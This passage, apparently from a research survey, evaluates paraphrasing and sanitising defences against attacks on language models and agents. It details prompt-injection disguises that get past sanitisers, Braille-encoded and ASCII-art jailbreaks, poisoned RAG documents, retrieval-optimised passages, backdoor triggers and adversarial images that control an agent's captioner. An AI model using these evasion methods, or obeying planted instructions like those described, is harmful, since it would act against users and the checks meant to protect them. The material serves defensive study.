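The version of *AgentDojo* used here has 949 attack cases. If these were independent trials, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But every case used the same attack template, so the result applies only to that template.

The template also seems easy to recognise. In the same paper's tests of a related attack, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was both agent and sanitiser, and sanitising cut attack success from 21.0% to 0.6%. The sanitiser's confidence in its output was also almost the same with and without an injection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think this is because many existing attacks contain obvious features such as special tags.

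They therefore built a stronger test for the Slack tasks, in which an agent handles messages in a workplace chat program. It has three stages, and each attack moves to the next stage only if it has failed so far:

1. The attacker uses a standard *AgentDojo* attack.
2. The attacker tries seven templates that disguise the instruction as routine information, such as a note from the user or an entry in a task list. Some also contain an obvious attack as a decoy.
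3. A language model rewrites the attack up to ten times. It knows what kind of defence is in place, sees examples of earlier successes and failures, and receives feedback from the defence.

No attacks got past the sanitiser in the first stage, 12.5% did in the second, and another 17.5% did in the third, for a total of 30.0%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect injections and then removes them, let through 75.5% of attacks.

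An eighth of the attacks had already succeeded in the second stage, using fixed templates that were not tailored to this sanitiser, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe it as failing significantly only in the third. The total also reflects a small effort, since an attacker who can send many emails, or test attacks on a copy of the system, could try far more than ten rewrites.

One successful attack paired an obvious injection, which served as a decoy, with a second instruction labelled as a verified request from the user. The sanitiser removed the decoy but kept the second instruction, which its output described as appearing to be legitimate information about an authenticated user. The agent then sent the attacker's link to a colleague.

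In a separate test, the researchers wrote a standard attack in Braille characters. The sanitiser wrote in its explanation that the Braille could be hiding something and that it had removed the Braille, but in its output it had translated the instruction into plain English. The agent then booked the attacker's choice of hotel. The sanitiser caught most of the other encodings the researchers tried.

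The zero on *AgentDojo* is therefore good evidence that a capable model can remove a known, conspicuous attack with a moderate loss of utility, but weak evidence that it would stop attackers who know a sanitiser is there. As the first section described, Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve other defences that had also done well on fixed tests.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some of the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In several *AgentDojo* tasks, the planted text replaces information that the agent needs. In one, it overwrites a bill that the user wants paid, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. In another, the agent has to send a summary to a colleague, and the test checks that she received exactly one new message. If the attack also makes the agent message her, the agent gets no credit for the summary.

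Under an attack that also names the tool the agent should misuse, correcting such faults raised GPT-4o's utility with no defence from 60.9% to 72.2%. The sanitiser raised utility under attack by 7 points on the original tasks, to 68.0%, but by only 0.4 points on the corrected ones, to 72.6%. Repeating the request gave 79.9% on the corrected tasks. The sanitiser still blocked far more attacks than repeating the request did. Attack success on the corrected tasks was 34.3% with no defence, 22.4% with the request repeated and 0.01% with the sanitiser.

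Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It counts an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool, but it adds that tool to the agent's plan whether or not the agent chose it. When this step was removed, attack success on undefended GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 9.3%, and the sanitiser reduced it to 2.6%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark produced most of the original successes. This is true for GPT-4o but not for Llama 3.3 70B, on which attack success fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%.

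The benchmark's measure of utility is also easy to satisfy. It checks whether the agent used certain tools, so Llama 3.3 70B could score 100% by calling every tool available. InjecAgent does not measure utility, so a defence that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using figures from either benchmark to evaluate security.

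### Deleting only the instructions

In its own *AgentDojo* tests, CommandSans harmed legitimate work less than the sanitiser did. The tested version was trained partly on synthetic tool results containing injections.

| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CommandSans | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
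| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

The starting figures for GPT-4o differ from those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues for the same type of attack, so the two defences cannot be ranked from these numbers. *CommandSans* provides a more useful comparison, between its basic version, which deletes all instructions to an AI, and a similar model that Das and colleagues trained to delete only malicious injections. The basic version cut attack success on GPT-4o to 5.8%, even though its training data contained no attacks, while the similar model cut it only to 21.9%. Deleting all instructions is easier because the model does not have to decide whether an instruction is malicious, and it can learn the task from ordinary training data.

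Results were worse on code. BIPIA, another benchmark, plants instructions in emails, tables, articles and code. The basic version cut attack success from 68.5% to 5.5% on emails but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on questions about code. Das and colleagues found that this version had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. The labelling rule covers only instructions addressed to an AI, so it misses code that an agent can still copy or run.

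Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to plant one email in the inbox of an agent that would then summarise messages on another subject. The attackers had the source code and could see which words CommandSans deleted, but did not have the model's parameters. Their success rate was 34.4% without the defence and 2.8% with it.

Only two methods worked. One inserted punctuation inside words so that the labelling model missed those words, and Das and colleagues retrained the model to resist this. The other presented the order as a third party's compliance rule, which can have the same effect as a command if the agent chooses to obey it. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded this way, but retraining on odd punctuation does not address this method, and Das and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

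### Paraphrasing without the user's request

*INFUSE* tested a paraphraser that, unlike the firewall sanitiser, does not see the user's request. It is instructed to rewrite each tool result as neutral, factual information, remove commands, and copy code, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly. The same model is used as both paraphraser and agent.

The defence tests covered five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. These figures are average attack success rates, and they are much higher than the 19.6% average for undefended agents on the full benchmark because the researchers chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

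| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | Blocks tool results that a safety classifier flags | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | The same, with a different classifier | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites tool results as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | Marks tool results as untrusted data | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the agent to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |

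Paraphrasing did about as well as the guard models and far worse than two defences that leave the text intact. One of these, instructional hardening, puts the user's request in brackets, tells the agent to follow only that request, and repeats the rule after every tool result. It raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 on Gemma 3 12B.

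Attack success rose slightly with paraphrasing on two models, by 2.5 points on GPT-4o mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may be due to chance or to differences in the tasks tested, since the paraphraser ran on only seven of the ten tasks for most models. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the language model that scored the attacks missed 24 of 60 cases in which human annotators judged that the agent had obeyed the attack.

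The paraphraser's instructions suggest two reasons for its poor performance. First, it has to copy code and file paths exactly, and many of the attacks rely on an agent running a command or changing a configuration file. Second, it may make an order more convincing by rewriting it as a neutral fact. "Add this package before you start" could become "The project requires this package". The expert attackers who got past CommandSans with a compliance rule, and the templates that got past the firewall sanitiser, disguised instructions in much the same way. *INFUSE* also found that undefended GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate prerequisites for the task.

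Giving a rewriter the user's request might help it remove such an instruction entirely. Comparing the two papers cannot show whether it does, because their models, tasks and attacks also differed.

### When the agent needs the instructions

Most prompt injection benchmarks treat every instruction in a tool result as hostile, but real documents are full of instructions that an agent should follow, such as the installation steps for a program it needs. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *No More, No Less*. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they moved a necessary detail from the user's request into a file or command output that the agent was likely to see. They placed a distractor next to this cue, instructing the agent to do something harmless but irrelevant. In one task, the cue gives the number of records a damaged database should contain, and the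 distractor is an instruction to create a file recording the computer's system version.

Mavali and colleagues tested the firewall sanitiser with its original instructions and without the minimiser. They also tested Soft Instruction Control (SIC), which rewrites every tool result to remove all instructions, even those relevant to the user's request. To check its rewriter, SIC adds a known instruction to each text and stops the agent if that instruction remains after the rewrite. It also stops the agent if a second check finds any other instruction. The results below are for GPT-5.4 mini. The second column counts only tasks that the agent could solve with full instructions and in which it saw the cue.

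| Defence | Tasks completed | Completed after seeing the cue | Runs in which it obeyed the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| SIC | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Firewall sanitiser | 24.1% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Repeating the request, with a warning | 30.2% | 63.6% | 15.1% |

SIC stopped almost all the distractors, but the agent also did almost none of its work. Some of that loss may come from SIC stopping the agent altogether. The firewall sanitiser, which is given the user's request, preserved more of the useful instructions, but the agent still completed about a third fewer tasks than it would have without the sanitiser. The sanitiser also let through more distractors than its results on *AgentDojo* would suggest, perhaps because these distractors resemble normal project chores and contain none of the usual signs of an attack.

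Repeating the request did better than the sanitiser on all three measures and needed no extra model. This version also warns the agent not to obey instructions in the tool result, which makes it similar to the instructional hardening in *INFUSE*. The agent still has the full text, so it can use a cue that a rewriter might have deleted. However, the defended results come from a single run. Mavali and colleagues worded each distractor to seem relevant to the task, but did not adapt the distractors to the defences. Repeating the request barely worked against the attempts to steal data on τ-bench.

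With the sanitiser, task completion on two open models fell from 36.0% to 3.0% (MiniMax-M2.7) and from 26.8% to 4.1% (Qwen3.6-35B). Excessive deletion is probably not the main cause, because completion also fell to about 5% with Task Shield, a defence that adds warnings to tool results without deleting anything. With either defence, the planted text appeared in only 6% to 7% of runs, compared with more than 80% normally, so the agents were apparently getting very little done. The extra model calls may have used up the time allowed for each task. If so, the failure is a practical drawback of running a second model on every command.

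The choice of agent mattered more than any of these defences. With no defence, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the distractors it saw and completed 77% of the tasks it was capable of after seeing the cue. GPT-5.5, which was slightly better at the original tasks, ignored only 27%. Mavali and colleagues suggest training agents to judge which instructions are relevant, instead of relying on a filter to remove the irrelevant ones. Such an agent could use the whole document and its own plan, whereas a separate rewriter has to decide what the agent will need before the agent has read the document.

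## Attacks that survive translation

A translator can't discard the part of an input that the user's task depends on without also ruining legitimate inputs. If an attack works only through that part, it will get past any translator that leaves the system usable.

Let c(x) be the content of input x that the task needs, such as the amount and account number on an invoice. A faithful translator T preserves this content, so c(T(x)) = c(x). If an attack's success depends only on c(x), the attack succeeds on T(x) exactly when it succeeds on x.

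Suppose a supplier changes banks and sends an invoice with its new account number, and a fraudster sends an invoice that is identical except for the account number. Neither text shows which number is genuine. A translator that removed new account numbers would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the supplier from getting paid.

Real translators are never perfectly faithful, and many attacks depend partly on wording, so only experiments can show how much a given translator helps against a given attack.

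### One invoice, three attacks

Suppose that a company's AI assistant reads an email that looks like a printing firm's usual invoice, for £2,400 due on 30 June. The user has asked the assistant to pay it. An attacker wrote the email and included three attacks:

- a gibberish suffix, optimised to make the assistant's model obey the email
- an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address
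- the attacker's bank account number in place of the printing firm's

The table gives the likely effect of each kind of translation, judging by the evidence in earlier sections.

| Translation | Gibberish suffix | Instruction to forward | False account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | Usually lost | Kept in new words | Kept |
| Summary for the task of paying the invoice | Lost | Usually lost | Kept |
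| Brief caption of a screenshot | Lost | Lost | Lost, along with the amount |
| Full transcription of a screenshot | Copied, perhaps with errors | Copied | Copied |

A plain paraphraser is likely to keep the instruction because it is part of the email's content. It will usually drop the suffix, although Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna often turned such suffixes into readable requests.

The effect of a caption depends on how detailed it is. A brief caption, such as "an invoice from a printing firm", stops all three attacks but leaves the assistant unable to pay. A full transcription puts the suffix back into the text. A single misread character might disable the suffix, since *Talking Nonsense* found that changing one token broke most gibberish prompts. But a more accurate text recogniser would make fewer such mistakes.

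The false account number survives every translation that still lets the assistant pay the invoice.

### Telling the translator about the task

The main reply to the argument is that a translator doesn't have to be faithful to the whole text. If it is given the user's task, it needs to keep only what that task requires. When the task is to pay an invoice, a good summary leaves out the instruction to forward old ones. The firewall sanitiser that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested works this way.

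This is a good defence against the forwarding instruction, but it doesn't help with a false account number, an inflated amount or an earlier due date, because those attacks are about the task itself. To catch the false account number, the system has to compare it with something outside the email, such as the account that received the last payment. A translator could have access to that record, but it would then be checking the invoice as well as translating it.

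An attacker can also make an irrelevant instruction look relevant. The email might claim that the supplier requires old invoices to be forwarded as a check before payment. Similar disguises got past the firewall sanitiser.

How broad the user's request is also matters. If the user asks the system to "deal with my inbox", almost any request in an email could be relevant, whereas "pay this invoice" rules out many of them.

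### False documents

Like the false account number, a false claim in a document survives translation because it contains no instruction for a translator to remove. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems are an obvious target. They search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model answers from those passages. An attacker can publish a false claim on a web page and wait for the system to copy the page into its collection.

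*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) automates this attack. The system changes a fact in a genuine document, then generates questions that different kinds of readers might ask and works them into the text. It rewrites the document for up to 20 rounds to make it rank higher in searches and mislead a language model more often. It gets feedback from a search model and a language model that the attacker runs, so the attacker doesn't need to know which models the target uses or what its users will ask.

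In 1,000 trials on biomedical literature, the researchers added one false document at a time to the collection. GPT-4o mini answered the questions and, in the defence tests, also did the paraphrasing. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the attacker's claim for MIRAGE and three other attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Question paraphrased | Retrieved documents paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
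| MIRAGE | 78.3% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| False document with the expected question copied into it | 56.3% | 55.0% | 56.2% |
| Planted instruction | 38.9% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Document with optimised tokens that raise its search ranking | 37.6% | 31.6% | 45.6% |

These percentages apparently count only the trials in which the search returned the attacker's document, because each works out to a whole number of those trials. Over all 1,000 trials, MIRAGE's success rate would be 59.3% with no defence, 55.8% with the question paraphrased and 56.3% with the documents paraphrased.

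Paraphrasing the question did little against MIRAGE, because the attack had already prepared the document for many possible questions. Paraphrasing the documents didn't help much either, because the paraphraser kept the false claim. Planted instructions also succeeded about as often after the documents were paraphrased, as one would expect when the paraphraser isn't given the task.

The attacker's document, which contained optimised tokens, became more persuasive after paraphrasing, and the share of answers that cited it rose from 14.9% to 31.7%. The system paraphrased documents only after the search, so the odd tokens had already raised the document's ranking. The paraphraser then probably tidied up text that had looked suspicious or confusing. A translator can therefore help an attacker if it removes the clumsy part of an attack after that part has had its effect.

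Detection would not be a good way to decide which documents to translate. When GPT-4o mini had to identify poisoned documents, it caught 86.4% of those with optimised tokens but only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. Retrieving 20 documents instead of five didn't help much either. MIRAGE misled the model less often when its document was present, but the search returned that document more often, so the success rate over all trials stayed at about 60%.

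### Passages built to be retrieved

A planted instruction in a large collection is harmless until a search returns it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added malicious text to 11 standard document collections and found that ordinary questions never retrieved it. They then developed a method for getting it into the results.

Many search systems convert each question and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The attack adds at most ten tokens to a malicious text to move its embedding closer to that of a chosen question. It samples thousands of token sequences, keeps the best-scoring fifth, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. The attacker needs only black-box access to the embedding model, and this access can cost as little as $0.21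 per question. With ten added tokens, the malicious text appeared in the top five results 95.6% of the time on average.

Chang and colleagues tested a defence that reworded each question in five ways. This lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections, but the rate fell to about 44% on TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific papers on the pandemic. They also mention a larger drop on the web passages in MSMARCO, to 67.9%, but the rate there was only 69.8% without the defence.

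Attackers could easily adapt by choosing tokens that worked for several rewordings. When Chang and colleagues tested these tokens on other rewordings, the retrieval rate rose to 79.1% on MSMARCO, higher than with no defence. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, it rose from 95.8% to 97.6%.

This defence translates the user's words but not the attacker's, so it works only if the attack depends on how the user phrases the question. Two wordings of the same question usually have similar embeddings, because embeddings represent meaning. Agents often reword questions anyway. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, an agent replaced users' questions with its own, sometimes quite different, search terms. A single malicious email with the ten tokens still reached the top five results in 98% to 100% of cases. A false invoice prepared this way could appear whenever someone asked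 the assistant about printing costs.

Paraphrasing the documents before the system computes their embeddings might work better, because it would change the attacker's tokens. Chang and colleagues did not test this, but they did test masking. Masking ten random tokens in a document had no effect on retrieval, whereas masking the attacker's tokens reduced it noticeably. A paraphraser wouldn't need to find the attacker's tokens, because it rewrites everything. However, many of those tokens were ordinary words related to the subject, such as "business" in a financial collection. A paraphraser could turn them into a fluent sentence on the same subject, which might rank just as well.

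### Fluent text that misleads a classifier

Older attacks on text classifiers make small changes to words, and paraphrasing undoes most of the damage. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Misspelling key words cut its accuracy from 91.7% to 15.5%, and replacing them with synonyms cut it to 4.7%. Their defence uses GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarise and backtranslate each review, then takes a vote over the labels the classifier gives the three versions. This restored accuracy to 89.5% against misspellings and 79.1% against synonyms.

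*From Insight to Exploit* describes a newer attack that rewrites the whole text. A language model explains which features led the classifier to flag a message, writes instructions for avoiding them, and uses those instructions to rewrite the message. It tries again, up to eight times, until the message gets past the classifier and still seems similar enough to the original. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the attack's success rate ranged from 47% on one set of spam to 97% on hate speech.

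The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the messages that had fooled the classifier. The table gives the mitigation rate, the share of these messages that the classifier labelled correctly after paraphrasing. The last column gives the rate for a cruder attack, which tells the model to ignore its task and supplies a false answer.

| Kind of text | Rewritten, GPT-4o | Rewritten, Llama-3-70B | Injected instruction, Llama-3-70B |
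|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.6% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Other spam | 25.2% | 18.7% | 88.5% |
| Hate speech | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4% | 4.5% | 36.4% |
| False news | 10.0% | 1.5% | 55.1% |

Mitigation rates for a simpler version of the rewriting attack fell in a similar range, between 1.9% and 40.0% on GPT-4o. The attacker has already found a fluent wording that the classifier misclassifies, and another fluent wording is often no easier to classify correctly.

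Paraphrasing did especially badly on hate speech and toxic comments because the paraphraser tends to tone them down, which removes the evidence the classifier needs and so helps the attacker. This may also explain why paraphrasing rarely helped when hate speech came with an injected instruction. Even if the paraphraser removed the instruction, it gave the classifier a milder message.

However, some of the messages may no longer have fit their original label. *From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges that its rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive. In one example, the attack replaced an insulting word for a woman with "this person". A classifier that accepts the new version may be right, and no paraphraser could restore an insult that the attacker had removed. The low rates for hateful and toxic text therefore make paraphrasing look somewhat worse than it is.

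Paraphrasing weakened the injected instructions more here than in the tests by Chen, He and colleagues, where it made almost no difference. This may be because the injections here combined special characters with an imitation of a finished answer. Both rely partly on form, which a paraphraser is likely to change.

### Encoded requests

An encoded request hides its meaning from a model's safety training but leaves enough for the model to work it out. Attackers have used ciphers, Braille, and the programs and logic problems that Zhang, Guan and colleagues paired with decoy images. What happens in translation depends mainly on whether the translator can read the encoding:

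- If it can't, it may drop or scramble the encoded part, which destroys the message.
- If it can, it may write the message out in plain language. A target model will probably refuse a harmful request in this form, but it may obey a planted instruction. The firewall sanitiser made this mistake when it translated a Braille instruction into English.
- Whether or not it can read the message, it may copy the encoding unchanged. The attack then works as before if the target can read it.

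Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing against ArtPrompt, a jailbreak that uses ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The attacker draws the word most likely to cause a refusal and writes the rest of the request in ordinary English. The researchers tried 50 harmful requests on five models from 2023, first with the single most effective font and then with no restriction on fonts. The table gives attack success rates.

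| Model | One font, no defence | One font, paraphrase | Any font, no defence | Any font, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 46% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Claude 2 | 20% | 0% | 52% | 8% |
| Gemini Pro | 60% | 14% | 76% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 36% | 17% | 52% | 39% |

Jiang, Xu and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing helps by disrupting the arrangement of the characters. The results vary a lot between models. Each request counts for two percentage points, so the increases on GPT-4 are only one or two requests, while the increase on Llama 2 is five. Splitting the text into different tokens was less effective than paraphrasing. With any font allowed, it left the average at 52% and raised GPT-4's rate from 32% to 56%. The researchers guess that the splitting added spaces to the drawings, which in effect created a new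 font.

Destroying the drawing doesn't always stop the attack, because the models could hardly read it anyway. GPT-4 did best, but it identified only 25% of single characters and 3% of strings of two to four characters. The attack works partly because a model can guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. If a paraphrase leaves a gap, the model may still guess the word, or the paraphraser may guess it and fill it in.

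Current models are much more capable, so a paraphraser today should decode such text more often. Some evidence suggests that better decoding helps against jailbreaks. After Jiang, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art, its accuracy at the task rose from 10% to 72%, and the share of ArtPrompt requests that got a maximally harmful answer fell from 72% to 64%.

A defender against jailbreaks should therefore choose a translator that decodes encoded text at least as well as the target model does, and have it write out the result. For documents from strangers, decoding is useful only if the system then checks the decoded text against the user's task.

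### Hidden triggers

A backdoor trigger can be a word or a style of writing. A poisoned classifier gives any text containing the trigger the label the attacker chose, regardless of the text's content. In principle, translation is ideal for removing triggers, because they usually have nothing to do with the task.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues tested their three-way vote on four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a poetic style, and a particular sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause. They poisoned two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that sorts news articles by topic. The table gives the share of triggered texts that the classifier mislabelled.

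| Trigger | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, defended | News, no defence | News, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 12.3% | 98.9% | 9.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 13.7% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Poetic style | 78.7% | 23.5% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Sentence structure | 87.4% | 43.7% | 100% | 3.3% |

The defence removed most word and sentence triggers. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary mistakes, since the defended review classifiers also mislabelled 5% to 12% of clean reviews. Style triggers were harder to remove, especially from news. The defence removed almost all structure triggers from news but left them in many reviews, and it is unclear why.

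The paraphraser also had the advantage of being told to remove distinctive styles and complex sentence structures, which describes two of the four triggers. A paraphraser that simply restated the text might leave more of the style and structure intact. The paraphraser's ability matters as well. A version of the defence based on GPT-2, a much smaller model trained on GPT-4o's rewrites, was almost as good against rare words but let through 64.6% of style triggers in news.

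An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that the task requires. For instance, the trigger could be a company's name in a system that sorts news by company. A paraphraser would have to keep the name, so the backdoor would survive for the same reason the false account number does.

### Results by type of attack

The table combines these results with three from earlier sections. Arrows show attack success before and after translation, unless the entry gives another measure.

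| Attack | Translation | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish suffix | Paraphrase of the prompt | 79% → 5% on Vicuna | Jain and colleagues |
| Planted instruction, fixed wording | Task-aware rewriting of tool results | 57.7% → 0.0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Planted instruction, adapted in stages | Task-aware rewriting of tool results | 30.0% got through | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
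| Planted instruction in a retrieved document | Plain paraphrase of the document | 38.9% → 39.3% | Chen, He and colleagues |
| Persuasive false document | Paraphrase of the question | 78.3% → 75.1% | Chen, He and colleagues |
| Persuasive false document | Paraphrase of the document | 78.3% → 74.4% | Chen, He and colleagues |
| Passage built to be retrieved | Paraphrase of the question | Retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections, and adapting the attack restored it | Chang and colleagues |
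| Misspelled words | Vote over three kinds of rewriting | Classifier accuracy 15.5% → 89.5% | Jiang, Ma and colleagues |
| Fluent rewriting of spam, abuse or false news | Paraphrase of the message | GPT-4o labelled 1% to 40% of successful attacks correctly | *From Insight to Exploit* |
| ASCII art, one font | Paraphrase of the prompt | 36% → 17% on average | Jiang, Xu and colleagues |
| ASCII art, any font | Paraphrase of the prompt | 52% → 39% on average | Jiang, Xu and colleagues |
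| Rare-word trigger | Vote over three kinds of rewriting | 100% → 12.3% (reviews), 98.9% → 9.4% (news) | Jiang, Ma and colleagues |
| Sentence-structure trigger | Vote over three kinds of rewriting | 87.4% → 43.7% (reviews), 100% → 3.3% (news) | Jiang, Ma and colleagues |
| Style trigger | Vote over three kinds of rewriting | 78.7% → 23.5% (reviews), 92.1% → 50.2% (news) | Jiang, Ma and colleagues |

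## Attacks aimed at the translator

The translator reads the attacker's input in its original form, so an attacker can target the translator as well as the model behind it. Some attacks, such as a false account number, survive because an accurate paraphrase keeps them. An attacker can also try to make the translation inaccurate, so that T(x) contains text the attacker chose instead of a fair version of x. Most translators are neural networks and can be manipulated in the same ways as other neural networks.

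### Gradients that seemed to be missing

Researchers learned this from the image-cleaning defences of 2017 and 2018. White-box attacks on images follow the gradient, and putting a transformation in front of the classifier can make the gradient useless. Compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so a tiny adjustment to a pixel may change the result sharply or not at all. If the defence transforms each image at random, a gradient from one run is wrong for the next.

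Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this effect obfuscated gradients. Inputs that fool the defended system still exist, but the usual search cannot find them. They developed two main ways to find these inputs.

The first approximates the missing gradient. A transformation g that cleans an image should return almost the same image, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real transformation, then calculates the gradient as if it had changed nothing:

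∇ₓ h(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ h(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Here h is the classifier. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an image that fools h. If g changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker can use a smooth function that behaves like g, again only for the gradient calculation.

The second method deals with randomness. At each step, the attacker samples several random transformations t and averages their gradients:

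∇ₓ E[h(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ h(t(x))]

E is the average over the transformations the defence might apply. The resulting image fools the classifier under most of them, so the attacker does not need to know which one the defence will apply.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack for three defences that transform the input.

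| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformations from Guo and colleagues | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| *PixelDefend* | 46% | 9% |

The new attack succeeded against random resizing even when an image counted as a success only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had considered an attack on the full range of random choices computationally impossible.

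*Defense-GAN*, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce, was partly successful. Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator could produce but the classifier got wrong. A perfect search for the closest image would have returned these unchanged, but the actual search is imperfect and altered some of them, so the best attack on the defence worked only 45% of the time.

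They also listed signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which should be impossible because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another is that an attacker with no limit on changes to the image sometimes still fails.

Designers kept making similar mistakes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that randomly masks an image and then reconstructs it. Its designers tested it with an attack that approximated the gradient but did not properly average over the randomness. An attack that did both left the system less accurate than the same type of classifier with adversarial training and no masking or reconstruction.

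These methods don't carry over neatly to paraphrasing. A paraphrase replaces many tokens, so an attacker who depends on exact tokens cannot assume that the output roughly equals the input. But an attacker who writes a persuasive order in plain English doesn't need to know anything about the paraphraser, because they can reasonably assume that the output will mean roughly the same thing.

### Making a paraphraser repeat gibberish

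Jain and colleagues showed that exact tokens can get through too, if the attacker knows the paraphraser's parameters. The attacker first finds an adversarial string that works on the target model, then searches for a different input that makes the paraphraser output that string.

They tested the second stage with Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and GCG as the search method. They found an input, also gibberish, whose "paraphrase" contained all ten tokens of the adversarial string in the right order. The target model would then receive the string as if there were no defence.

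Jain and colleagues demonstrated this only once and did not measure how often the search succeeds. The string was half as long as the 20-token suffixes in their main tests. They expected the attack to be much harder against a paraphraser whose parameters and prompt are secret.

The result is still informative because the same search method did poorly against their perplexity filter. A single string had to fool the target and also look like ordinary text to pass the filter, and these aims conflicted. At the highest setting that left the attack any real effect, only 20% of the strings passed the stricter version of the filter. An attack on a paraphraser avoids this conflict because it uses one string for the paraphraser and another for the target.

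Jain and colleagues found that random retokenisation, the simplest translator they tested, was harder to exploit. They attacked it with adversarial strings made of single characters separated by spaces, which leave little to split further. On Vicuna, these strings succeeded 11% of the time, no more often than plain harmful requests and far less often than the original suffixes (52%). Retokenisation follows a fixed procedure with some randomness, so it has no learned behaviour to manipulate.

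### A product photo that changes its own caption

A captioner gives an attacker more options, because it can turn an invisible change in pixels into readable text. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on agents that use websites. They wrote 200 tasks in which an attacker tries to divert the agent, using VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop.

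The attacker is an ordinary seller who can alter only the photo of their own product. Each colour value can change by at most 16 steps out of 256, which people are unlikely to notice, and the photo fills less than 5% of the agent's screenshot. The attacker tries either to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a price or colour, or to make it take an action, such as adding the product to the basket.

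The main agent used GPT-4o, which received the screenshot, the text of the page and a caption for each image, written by a small open model. Developers add such captions because they help agents with ordinary tasks. The captions show what can happen when an attacker controls a translator's output, although they were not a defence and did not replace the screenshot.

Wu and colleagues used the captioner's parameters to compute changes to the photo that made the captioner output text they had chosen. This text appeared in 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of runs.

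These two figures separate the translator's weakness from the target model's:

attack success = survival × obedience

Survival is the share of translations that contain the attacker's message, and obedience is how often the target model acts on the message when it survives. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 0.31 and survival was 0.92, so obedience was 0.31 / 0.92, or about 34%. Against the older GPT-4V, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs. If its captions were corrupted equally often, its obedience was about 73%. On that assumption, GPT-4o was safer because it was less obedient, while the captioner was just as easy to control.

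The researchers also tested a black-box attack on two other versions of the GPT-4o agent, one in which GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and one without captions.

| Source of captions | Attack | Captions with the attacker's message | Attack success | Implied obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | White-box | 92% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-4o itself | Black-box | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| None | Black-box | – | 10% | – |

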